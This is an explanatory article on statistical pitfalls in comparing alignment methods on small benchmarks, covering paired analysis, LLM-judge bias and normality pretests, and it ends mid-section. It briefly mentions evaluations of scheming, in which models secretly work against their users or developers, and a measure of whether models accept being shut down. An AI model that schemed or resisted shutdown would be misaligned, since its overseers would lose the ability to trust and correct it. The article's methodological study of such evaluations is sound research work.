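# Statistical errors in comparing alignment methods on small benchmarks

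## What a comparison of two alignment methods measures

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make a language model behave as its developers or users intend. To learn whether one method works better than another, researchers test both on a benchmark and compare the average scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, called items, and those used in alignment research often have only a few dozen to a few hundred. With so few items, chance can shift an average by several percentage points, so whether a study reports a difference depends heavily on how the researchers analyse the scores. Some common analysis practices find differences that don't exist far more often than the 5% of the time researchers think they have accepted. Others hide real improvements or produce effect sizes that readers will misinterpret.

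*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts alignment methods by the part of the system they change. Preference fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to favour the kinds of answer that people preferred in earlier comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization are well-known versions. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Prompting changes only the input, for example through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Prompting requires almost no resources, and according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), activation steering still has difficulty outperforming it. It is therefore unclear whether a more elaborate method beats a paragraph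 of instructions, and the answer may depend on a difference of a few points.

### Why the benchmarks are small

Benchmark items take a lot of work to produce. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that the most common way to get items was to write new ones by hand, in 43.3% of cases. In alignment work, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) must often read each answer as well, because there is no answer key for behaviour such as a tactful refusal. The behaviour being tested may also be narrow. A researcher testing whether a model will delete a file without permission runs out of different scenarios fairly soon and then starts paraphrasing earlier ones.

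Subscales further reduce the number of items behind each score. In the same review, 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their subject as a composite of several abilities or traits, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately. This is sensible, but it splits a 200-item benchmark with four components into four benchmarks of 50 items.

A carefully chosen small benchmark can represent a behaviour better than a large one chosen carelessly, according to the review. But the usual statistical advice does not fit small benchmarks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that existing guidance mostly assumes large benchmarks, while many people now work with custom test sets of fewer than 100 items.

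### Two methods, 50 items, ten answers per item

Suppose a team wants a model to decline requests for dangerous help, and writes 50 such requests to test it. The team compares a system prompt (Method A) with preference fine-tuning (Method B). It does the fine-tuning in a single training run, which produces one model and has its own random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the team collects ten answers to each request under each method, 1,000 in all, and marks each answer pass or fail.

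An item's score is the share of its ten answers that pass. The paired difference for an item is its score under B minus its score under A, so an item that passes four times in ten under A and seven times in ten under B has a paired difference of 30 points. If A averages 50% and B averages 58%, the mean paired difference is 8 points. In this example, the paired differences also have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the mean) of 25 points, because B scores much higher than A on some items and lower on others.

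Would the 8 points turn up again if the team repeated the experiment? Three things could come out differently.

One source of error is the choice of items. The team could have written 50 other requests that were just as good, and some of those would have been harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Each model always gives the same answer to a given question, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. But the number a model gets right varies from one set of 100 questions to another with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two questions is very weak evidence of which model is better.

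Another source of error is the sampling of answers. If four of ten answers to an item pass, six of the next ten may pass. Sampling more answers per item reduces this error, and with unlimited answers it would disappear, unlike the error from the choice of items.

The remaining source of variation is the training run, which researchers most often leave out of their experiments. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes sets of five models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model, the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. This nine-point gap is larger than method B's entire advantage in the example.

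People skip retraining because it costs money. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method for safe and helpful answers, reports that the budget did not allow retraining every model from several seeds. The researchers instead kept each trained adapter (a small set of added weights) fixed and had the models answer 50 prompts five times each. Win rates moved by a few points. The paper states that this isolates the sampling of answers and does not substitute for retraining. Wang groups training seeds and answer sampling together as prediction noise, which works well enough for comparing finished models. For alignment methods it seems better to separate them, because a thousand more answers from one trained model give no information about what the next training run would produce.

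### The size of the error

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation that the mean would show if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a large unseen population of similar items, which gives the textbook formula:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the item scores and n is the number of items. When each item has a single answer that passes or fails, and a share p of them pass, the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 items and a pass rate of 50% that is √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points. A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 36% to 64%. At a pass rate of 90% the standard error is still 4.2 points. (The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the mean follows a normal distribution, an assumption that small samples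 can break.)

Sampling more answers per item reduces the standard error, but past about ten answers, only adding items reduces it much further. Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into a part from the items and a part from the answers, and only the second part shrinks as answers accumulate. His worked example assumes that the items' true pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the item part 1/12 and the answer part 1/6 divided by the number of answers per item. With 50 items, the standard error would then be 7.1 points with one answer per item, 4.5 with ten, and 4.1 with unlimited answers.

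Some researchers try to eliminate sampling error by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against this. A model that used to pass an item 60% of the time will now always pass it, and one that passed 40% of the time will always fail. In a true-or-false version of the same worked case, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 50 items, that puts the standard error back at 7.1 points, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. The team has also measured a model that behaves differently from the one it may plan to deploy.

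The comparison applies the formula to the paired differences. Their standard deviation is 25 points, so the standard error is 25/√50 = 3.5 points and the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from 1.1 to 14.9 points. If the answers under B vary about as much as those under A, a little over half of the variance comes from answer sampling, even with ten answers per item. With one answer per item from each method, the standard error would have been 8.5 points. Wang measured both components for a very large number of model pairs and also found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from answers is typically larger than the noise from items.

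### Four claims from the same data

The interval from 1.1 to 14.9 is right for one claim and wrong for others. The phrase "B beats A by 8 points" doesn't fully specify the estimand, which is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. The phrase may refer to these 50 items or to this kind of item. It may also refer to the one trained model that the team has or to the method that produced it. The table shows which sources of chance the interval has to include in each case.

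| | This trained model | The method |
|---|---|---|
| **These items** | answers | answers and training runs |
| **This kind of item** | answers and items | answers, items and training runs |

A claim about only these items and this trained model is the easiest to support. Only the answers could vary, so the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the interval narrows to between 2.9 and 13.1. Wang thinks this is rarely the right target, but gives the exception of a driving theory test whose questions are public. A list of known failures that a company wants fixed would be a similar case in alignment. But a team that writes 50 dangerous requests normally cares about the requests its users will write.

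The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It adds that the textbook standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Researchers therefore have to decide which accuracy they are measuring, because the formula does not determine it.

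The claim about this kind of item is weakened by the fact that few benchmarks draw their items at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and more used whatever data were available. The "population" is then something like all the items that the same people might have written in the same way. An interval for that population still reflects the uncertainty far better than one that treats the items as fixed, but it cannot correct for a biased selection.

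The team's data are insufficient for a claim about the method, because one training run gives no measure of how much training runs differ. If runs of method B varied with a standard deviation of only 3 points, the interval would extend from about −1 to 17 and include zero. Method A has no training run, but its results could vary similarly with the wording of the system prompt. A claim that prompting in general does worse than fine-tuning would have to hold for other prompts too, and Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing among the known weaknesses of prompting.

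### False positives, power and coverage

In the simplest statistical test, the team declares a difference between the two methods when the 95% confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. The false positive rate, also called the Type I error rate, is how often a test finds a difference when there is none, and with this rule it should be 5%. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the confidence interval contains the true value, and it should be 95%. When the true difference is zero, the two rates add up to 100%, so intervals that are too narrow produce extra false positives.

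Using too small a standard error can sharply raise the false positive rate. Suppose B is no better than A on average across all requests of this kind, though it does better on some and worse on others. If the team uses the standard error for a claim about these items (2.6 points) instead of the one for a claim about this kind of item (3.5 points), the false positive rate is about 15% rather than the intended 5%. If the standard error is half as large as it should be, the rate is about 33%.

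Power is how often a test detects a real difference of a given size. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the team would detect a true advantage of 8 points in about 62% of experiments, and one of 4 points in about 20%. The true advantage would need to be about 10 points to reach the conventional 80%. When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference. The interval excludes zero only if the observed difference exceeds 6.9 points, so if B's true advantage is 4 points, every experiment that finds B significantly better overstates the advantage by more than 70%.

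HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 coding tasks, also has this problem. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance when researchers take one answer per task and do not pair the scores.

### Probabilities and logits

Some studies record the probability that the model assigns to the right answer instead of counting passes. Researchers can read off this probability when the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), as in a multiple-choice test. Miller recommends this where possible because it removes the error from sampling answers. Many studies then convert the probability p to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p).

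| Probability | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

The logit scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 covers 2.31 logits, slightly more than going from 0.50 to 0.90, although the first change affects 9 answers in 1,000 and the second affects 400. A one-logit gain moves a model from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.99 to 0.996. The logit difference, a related score, is the log-probability of one answer token, or set of tokens, minus that of its alternative. It equals the logit when the probabilities of the two alternatives sum to 1.

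### How often papers report any statistics

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduce benchmarks and found that in 16.0% of them, the researchers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes this finding more broadly, writing that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The articles appeared at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read them. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the categorical questions was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the 16.0% figure is not exact to the decimal. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review did not cover papers that compare alignment methods on an existing benchmark.

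There is little evidence on alignment papers specifically. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot audit in which one person coded ten papers. One of the ten met the marker for "reporting completeness", a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 40.4%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations in substance. Navaie calls the results indicative, which is appropriate given the wide interval. None of the audit's five markers records whether a paper ran a statistical test or gave error bars, so the audit is only indirect evidence about statistical errors.

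Malpractice here means a faulty default analysis, one that researchers use because it is familiar or because the software offers it, but that gives wrong answers on data like theirs. The word does not imply intent to deceive. Arawjo says the poor state of statistics in evaluation tools is not their developers' fault, since neither they nor many AI researchers seem to know which methods are appropriate. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a similar view from inside safety research. It covers a critique by the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that many tests for scheming (models secretly working against their users or developers) lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Sören Mindermann, who worked on one of the best-known studies of this type, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading suggests, but also wished that machine learning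 researchers had more training in experiment design.

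## Ignoring that both methods answered the same items: contemplative prompts on AILuminate

Researchers lose information when they analyse a comparison as though each method had answered different items. This happened in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to test prompts that draw on Buddhist ideas. The model answered the same 100 requests from AILuminate under each of seven conditions. AILuminate is a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers in categories such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation.

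In the standard condition the model received only the request, and in the other six the researchers added instructions. The "emptiness" instructions asked the model to treat its beliefs and goals as provisional and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Prior relaxation" had it first write down which of its assumptions might be wrong. Three other prompts covered mindfulness, non-duality (the idea that self and other are not really separate) and boundless care, and "contemplative alignment" combined all of these ideas. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100.

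| Condition | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain over standard | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.4 | 17.0 | | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 14.5 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 15.3 | 9.4 | < 0.001 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 14.8 | 10.0 | < 0.001 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 15.7 | 11.8 | < 0.001 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 | < 0.001 |
| Contemplative alignment | 74.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 | < 0.001 |

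The researchers compared the seven means with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether group means differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. They then used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of conditions using a stricter threshold to keep the chance of any false positive among all 21 pairs at 5%. Both tests, in the form used here, treat the groups as independent, which would be right if each condition had its own 100 requests. The published ANOVA statistic (F = 11.01) exactly matches the value that the formula for independent groups gives for the means and standard deviations in the table, so the analysis did ignore the pairing.

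Ignoring the pairing doesn't change the verdict for most of the prompts. The gain from contemplative alignment is nearly seven standard errors even without pairing (Cohen's d = 0.96). The doubtful case is the emptiness prompt, which gained 5.2 points, a difference that Laukkonen and colleagues report as not significant.

That p-value of 0.19 is high largely because of Tukey's correction. An unpaired t-test on the same means and standard deviations, with no correction, gives p = 0.02. Tukey's correction allows for 21 comparisons, although the published table lists only the six that involve the standard condition. A Bonferroni correction for those six still gives p = 0.12 (0.02 × 6). Correcting for fewer comparisons is therefore not enough to make the emptiness result significant, and whether it is significant depends on the pairing of scores by prompt.

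### The variance of a paired difference

The item scores have standard deviations σA and σB under conditions A and B, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is ρ. The correlation is high when items that score well under A also tend to score well under B.

The distance of an item's paired difference from the mean paired difference is B's distance from B's mean, minus A's distance from A's mean. Squaring this gives B's squared distance, plus A's squared distance, minus twice the product of the two distances. Averaged over all items, the squares become the variances σB² and σA², and the product becomes the covariance, which equals ρσAσB. So:

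variance of the paired difference = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

Dividing this variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of the mean paired difference. The unpaired formula has only the first two terms, which is equivalent to setting ρ to zero.

For the emptiness prompt, the published standard deviations are 17.04 and 14.46. Without pairing, the standard error is √((17.04² + 14.46²)/100) = 2.23 points. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes about half of the variance, and the standard error falls to 1.59. The table gives results for other correlations, with p-values uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

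| Correlation between item scores | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 2.23 | 0.8 to 9.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.4 to 9.0 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 2.1 to 8.3 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 3.0 to 7.5 | < 0.0001 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the emptiness result would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs (p = 0.03). It would stay significant as long as the correlation was at least about 0.44. The paper does not report the correlation, but its appendix links to the code and lists the commands for running the benchmark, so another team could estimate it from a rerun, although the answers would differ.

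Ignoring a positive correlation makes a test too conservative. At a correlation of 0.5, the unpaired t-test on these data would have a false positive rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%. It would also miss more real effects. If the emptiness prompt truly added 5 points, a paired t-test would detect this in about 88% of experiments, the unpaired one in 65%, and the Tukey test from the paper in about 19%. When teams use such comparisons to check that a change has not made a model more harmful, a test with low power makes them more likely to approve a model that has got worse.

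The repeated-measures ANOVA, the paired counterpart of the one-way ANOVA, first subtracts each item's average across all conditions. If every pair of conditions in this experiment correlated at 0.5, the F statistic would double to about 22.

### When pairing gains little

When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). A correlation ρ of 0.8 reduces it by 55%, one of 0.5 by 29%, and one of 0.2 by 11%. If the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still more accurate.

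Miller shows that only one source of correlation helps, which is agreement between the two models about which items are easy and which are hard. The randomness in sampling one model's answers has nothing to do with the randomness in sampling the other's, so pairing cannot cancel it. (Miller also works through a case with a correlation of 0.5 and says that pairing cuts the variance by a third. The formula in the same paper gives a half, so this looks like a slip.)

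Pairing therefore reduces the standard error less when each item has a single answer. In the earlier example, the items contribute a variance of 1/12 and a single pass/fail answer adds 1/6, so only a third of the variance in single answers comes from the items. If the true pass probabilities under the two methods correlate at 0.9, the single answers correlate at 0.3, and pairing cuts the standard error by 16%. With ten answers per item, the item scores correlate at 0.75, and pairing cuts the standard error in half.

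An alignment method can also change which items are hard, which is quite plausible in the AILuminate experiment. In one published example, a request for help cheating on a test, GPT-4o refused in a single sentence under standard prompting, but with sympathy and several paragraphs of study advice under the boundless care prompt. If standard prompting tended to produce short, low-scoring refusals on the most blatant requests, and the added instructions made only those refusals long and high-scoring, the item scores under the two prompts could correlate weakly. The correlation of 0.5 in the recalculation above is an assumption, and the true value could be well below it.

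Pairing loses almost no precision when the correlation between the two methods' scores is low. The paired t-test has fewer degrees of freedom than the unpaired test, which widens the 95% interval slightly. The multiplier is 1.98 instead of 1.97 with 100 items, and 2.26 instead of 2.10 with ten.

### Measured gains from pairing

In 2024, Miller recommended paired analysis for language model evaluations but did not measure how much it helps. The correlations between 0.37 and 0.64 in the paper's table of suggested results are for two invented models.

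A year later, Wang published measurements from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, when each model gives one answer per item, the variance of the paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's scores. An unpaired analysis would add the variances of both models, so pairing removes about half of the total. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Wang's data give some support to the value assumed for AILuminate, but they all come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and Wang says it is untested how far the findings extend to other evaluations.

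Pairing helps more when researchers also average several answers per item. On HumanEval, the difference between two typical models near 50% has a standard error of 6 points without pairing or averaging. Either method alone reduces this to 4 points, and both together reduce it to between 1 and 2, which lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Both are needed because pairing cancels only the shared difficulty of the items, and averaging removes only the randomness of the answers.

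In another of Wang's examples, two training runs of a coding model started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model). On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, a little short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints then raised it to 3.5. Averaging also changes the estimand, because the comparison is now between stretches of training rather than single models.

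Arawjo's 2026 simulations covered smaller benchmarks, using pass/fail comparisons with 15 to 100 items. Two of the interval methods were versions of the same Bayesian approach, one for independent groups and one for paired data. The version for independent groups gave intervals 31 points wide on average and detected 15% of the real differences. The paired version did better, giving intervals of 27 points and detecting 24%, but it still missed most of the differences.

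### Pass/fail scores and discordant pairs

When each item has one answer per method and the judge marks it pass or fail, a paired difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. There are tests made for this kind of data. Suppose two system prompts, A and B, each produce one answer to the same 100 requests:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 52 | 6 |
| **A fails** | 16 | 26 |

Prompt A passed 58 of the 100 items and prompt B passed 68. An unpaired test gives p = 0.14 for this 10-point difference. But only the 22 discordant pairs, the items that one prompt passed and the other failed, are evidence of a difference, because the other 78 items had the same result under both prompts. B passed 16 of the 22 and A passed 6.

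McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if the prompts were equally good, in which case each discordant pair would be as likely to favor A as B. The exact version adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, and gives p = 0.052.

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.035. This adjustment helps because a small number of discordant pairs can split in only a few ways, so the exact p-value moves in large steps and the exact test's real false positive rate ends up well below 5%. With five discordant pairs, the exact test cannot reach significance even if all five favour the same method. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact test had an average false positive rate of 1.0% and a power of 28%, compared with 1.9% and 33% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test does not guarantee a false positive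 rate of at most 5%, and its rate reached 7.7% in the worst simulated setting, although with 300 repetitions per setting some of that excess may be chance.

A confidence interval is more informative than either p-value, because it gives the size of the difference. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item to each kind of discordant pair. If b items pass only under B and a items pass only under A, out of n, it uses the adjusted shares

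q_B = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q_A = (a + 1)/(n + 2)

and the 95% interval is

(q_B − q_A) ± 1.96 × √([q_B + q_A − (q_B − q_A)²]/(n + 2))

In the example, q_B is 17/102 and q_A is 7/102. The interval runs from 0.6 to 19.0 points, which excludes zero and agrees with the mid-p test. It is also wide, so 100 items are too few to tell whether B's advantage is trivial or large.

The imaginary items matter most when there are few discordant pairs. If two methods get the same result on every item of a 20-item benchmark, the ordinary paired formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the methods perform identically. The Bonett–Price interval extends 12.6 points on either side of zero. Arawjo chose it as the default for paired pass/fail data partly because its coverage never fell below 90% in simulations.

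McNemar's test and this interval need a single result per item and method. A team with ten answers per item should calculate the share that pass for each item and method, then analyse the paired differences, as in the example of the 50 dangerous requests. Reducing the ten answers to one result by majority vote would discard information. It would also change the estimand, much as setting the temperature to zero does.

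### A judge that favours one method

Pairing cancels whatever the two methods share, such as item difficulty, but not a judge's tendency to score one method's answers higher than they deserve.

In the AILuminate experiment, the judge could reward answers for qualities other than safety. Harmfulness, clarity of refusal, avoidance of bias and acknowledgement of uncertainty made up 60% of the scoring rubric, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up the other 40%. The judge's instructions also said that a good answer should combine safe limits with depth and empathy "rather than just simple refusals". The contemplative prompts asked GPT-4o to show compassion and reflect on its assumptions, which is the sort of answer the rubric rewarded. If the overall scores follow the stated weights, an average rise of about 38 points on the wisdom, empathy and guidance criteria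 could produce contemplative alignment's 15.3-point gain without any improvement in safety. The paper breaks the scores down by type of hazard but not by criterion, so readers cannot rule this out.

The rubric defines harmfulness as the extent to which an answer could cause harm, but assigns a score of 100 when the answer "fully meets this criterion", so it is unclear whether 100 is the best score or the worst. The experiment also had no control prompt of similar length without the Buddhist content. Any instruction to think carefully before answering could have produced some of the gain, as could longer answers, which LLM judges tend to favour.

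Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the best argument for trusting comparisons by an imperfect judge. If the judge has the same biases when it rates a model before and after a change, they cancel in the difference. This is fairly believable for Kaplan's main measurements because the judge sorts answers into categories, such as whether a model accepts, conditionally accepts or refuses being shut down. An answer's tone should affect that classification less than it would affect a score for wisdom. The argument fails when the bias depends on the method, which can easily happen when a prompt changes an answer's style.

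When the bias does depend on the method, a more precise analysis is more likely to find a false difference, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose the emptiness prompt were no better than the standard one, but the judge gave its style 3 extra points. With 100 items and a correlation of 0.5 between item scores, the unpaired t-test would show a significant difference in about 19% of experiments and the paired test in 47%. With 400 items, the figure for the paired test would rise to about 96%.

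### Agreement with human raters does not rule this out

Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that its scores agree with human ratings on a sample of answers. They then run their tests on the raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with many kinds of judge bias and found that false positives remain far too common even when agreement is high.

For ratings on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call that range "almost perfect". The rate fell back to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement did mean fewer false positives, but with strong bias the rate was still about 37% when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.81.

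Measures of agreement pool all the answers, and most of the variation among answers comes from some being much better than others. A judge can therefore score high on agreement by getting that ordering nearly right, and still give one method a small bonus. A lot of random error in the judge's scores hides the bonus. A more accurate judge has less random error, so the same bonus becomes statistically significant.

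Arawjo also shows the problem with real data. Six LLM judges from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their averaged scores had "substantial agreement" with human ratings, with a kappa of 0.66, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. A test on the judges' scores found highly significant differences in quality between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores that trained human raters gave all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had rated essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high on a scale from 1 to 5, and essays on another slightly too low. Averaging the six judges' scores did not remove this bias because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

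### Correcting the scores with a human-scored subset

The remedy that Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. It uses human scores for a small random subset of the items to estimate the judge's error, and then corrects the result for the whole benchmark. For two methods on the same items, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores both methods' answers to every item, which gives a paired difference for each.
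2. Human raters score both answers to a random subset of the items, without knowing which method produced which answer.
3. For each item in the subset, the researchers subtract the judge's paired difference from the human one. The average of these gaps estimates how far the judge favours one method.
4. They add that average to the judge's mean paired difference over all the items.

The corrected gain's standard error has to include the uncertainty in both the judge's average gain and the average gap between the judge and human raters. Suppose human raters had scored 30 of the 100 AILuminate requests under the standard and contemplative alignment prompts, and had found a contemplative advantage 6 points smaller than the judge's. The corrected gain would be 9.3 points instead of 15.3. If the gaps on individual items had a standard deviation of 12 points and were unrelated to the judge's own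 paired differences, and if the item scores correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 4.0 to 14.6. The uncorrected interval, 12.1 to 18.4, would be narrower and would not contain the corrected estimate. Subtracting the 6 points but keeping the old standard error would also be wrong, because it would ignore the uncertainty in an average over 30 items.

The correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. Arawjo simulated a comparison of two system prompts on 60 items, in which the new prompt made answers better but shorter and the judge favored longer answers. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25. On the raw judge scores, the new prompt scored 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After human scoring of 15 items under both prompts, the corrected gain was 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83,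 so a researcher who checked only agreement would have seen no reason to correct the judge's scores. The correction changed the verdict in this way in about 63% of 60 repetitions of the simulation.

The method requires researchers to pick the subset at random and have humans score the same items under both alignment methods. They must also tune the judge's prompt on other items, because a judge tuned on the human-scored subset will look more accurate than it is. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human-scored items and advises at least 30.

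On a small benchmark, though, the judge may save little human work. If humans score m of N items, and r is the correlation between judge and human scores, the corrected analysis is about as precise as one with

m / (1 − r²(1 − m/N))

items scored by humans alone. With 30 of 100 items and an r² of 0.4, which Arawjo treats as the least that makes a judge worth using, this comes to 42 items. A team might reasonably decide to have people read all 200 answers instead. With thousands of items the judge is more useful, particularly if it tracks human scores closely.

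Human scores also can correct the judge only on the qualities the humans were asked to rate. If the raters had used the AILuminate experiment's rubric, which gives 40% of the weight to wisdom, empathy and guidance, the corrected result could still show a large gain even if the answers were no safer. Testing whether contemplative prompts make GPT-4o safer would require raters to score safety separately.

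## Choosing the test by first checking for normality

A team with a paired difference for every item still has to choose a significance test. Many researchers use a two-stage rule that starts with a normality pretest, which checks whether the data look normally distributed. If the data pass, they use a t-test. Otherwise, they use a test that replaces the values with their ranks, either the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data or the Mann–Whitney test for two independent groups.

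The most common pretest is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares the sorted values with the spacing typical of a normal sample of the same size. Researchers usually count a p-value below 0.05 as a failure. On paired benchmark data, choosing the test this way can raise the false positive rate well above 5%, even though it seems careful because the theory behind the t-test assumes normal data. It can also change what a study is testing without the researchers noticing.

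### Recent studies that use the rule

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, write the rule as an equation. Fourteen physicians tried two versions of a language-model system for searching hospital records and rated both. If p is the Shapiro–Wilk p-value for the 14 paired differences, then:

test = paired t-test if p ≥ 0.05, or Wilcoxon signed-rank test if p < 0.05

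The researchers applied this rule to each of seven ratings and used the Wilcoxon test for three of them. Two ratings were very close to the threshold. "Performance expectancy" had a pretest p-value of 0.045, so they used the Wilcoxon test, while "anxiety" had 0.052, so they used the t-test. Lee and colleagues also published both tests' results for every rating, and these always agree, so none of their conclusions depend on the rule.

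*CoWriter* (2026) describes a variant, also with 14 participants, that replaces the Shapiro–Wilk test with cut-offs for skewness and kurtosis (measures of lopsidedness and of heavy tails). Outside language-model research, *SciCom Wiki* (Wittenborg, Stehr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users of a wiki complete five search tasks in under three minutes on average. It used the Wilcoxon test for four tasks and a t-test for the fifth, although the hypothesis was about an average and only the t-test tests one.

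The rule also appears in comparisons of alignment methods. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave six models three system prompts: an empty one, one asking for a supportive and friendly companion, and one telling the model to strongly validate the user's feelings. The models answered 80 queries, 20 in each of four domains, in which a user describes an unhealthy behaviour and invites the model to go along with it. An LLM judge scored the answers, and Lalwani and Salam averaged each query's scores over the six models.

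They then ran Shapiro–Wilk tests on the scores. If the scores under all three prompts passed, they used a repeated-measures ANOVA. Otherwise they used the Friedman test, which ranks the three prompts within each query. They therefore used an ANOVA on the safety scores for work stress and body image, but a Friedman test on those for loneliness and substance use.

Choosing the test this way probably doesn't change the main finding that the validating prompt lowered safety, since the differences between prompts were significant in all four domains (p < 0.001). But readers cannot compare an F statistic of 31.1 for work stress with a Friedman statistic of 24.5 for loneliness. The paper also reports that effects on the quality of care varied between domains, a comparison that depends partly on which results were significant under two different kinds of test.

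The researchers also ran the pretest on the wrong data. A paired t-test assumes that the paired differences are normally distributed, not that the scores under each prompt are. If a few queries are much harder than the rest, the scores will be skewed under every prompt, but the skew may cancel when the researchers subtract one score from the other. Requiring all three sets of scores to pass also makes failure more likely. Even if all the scores were normal, at least one set would fail between 5% and 14% of the time, depending on how strongly the sets were correlated.

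*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning methods affect safety and fairness, reports a Shapiro–Wilk test before every analysis. No dataset passed, so the study used rank tests throughout. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) reports 60 Shapiro–Wilk tests on paired differences between prompting methods and a baseline. It used the Wilcoxon test for every comparison, which kept the results comparable.

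### Why samples that pass are unusual

The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error. To get a p-value, researchers compare it with the t distribution, which describes how the statistic varies over all possible samples from a normal population. But under the two-stage rule, they calculate the statistic only for samples that pass the pretest, and these can differ systematically from the rest.

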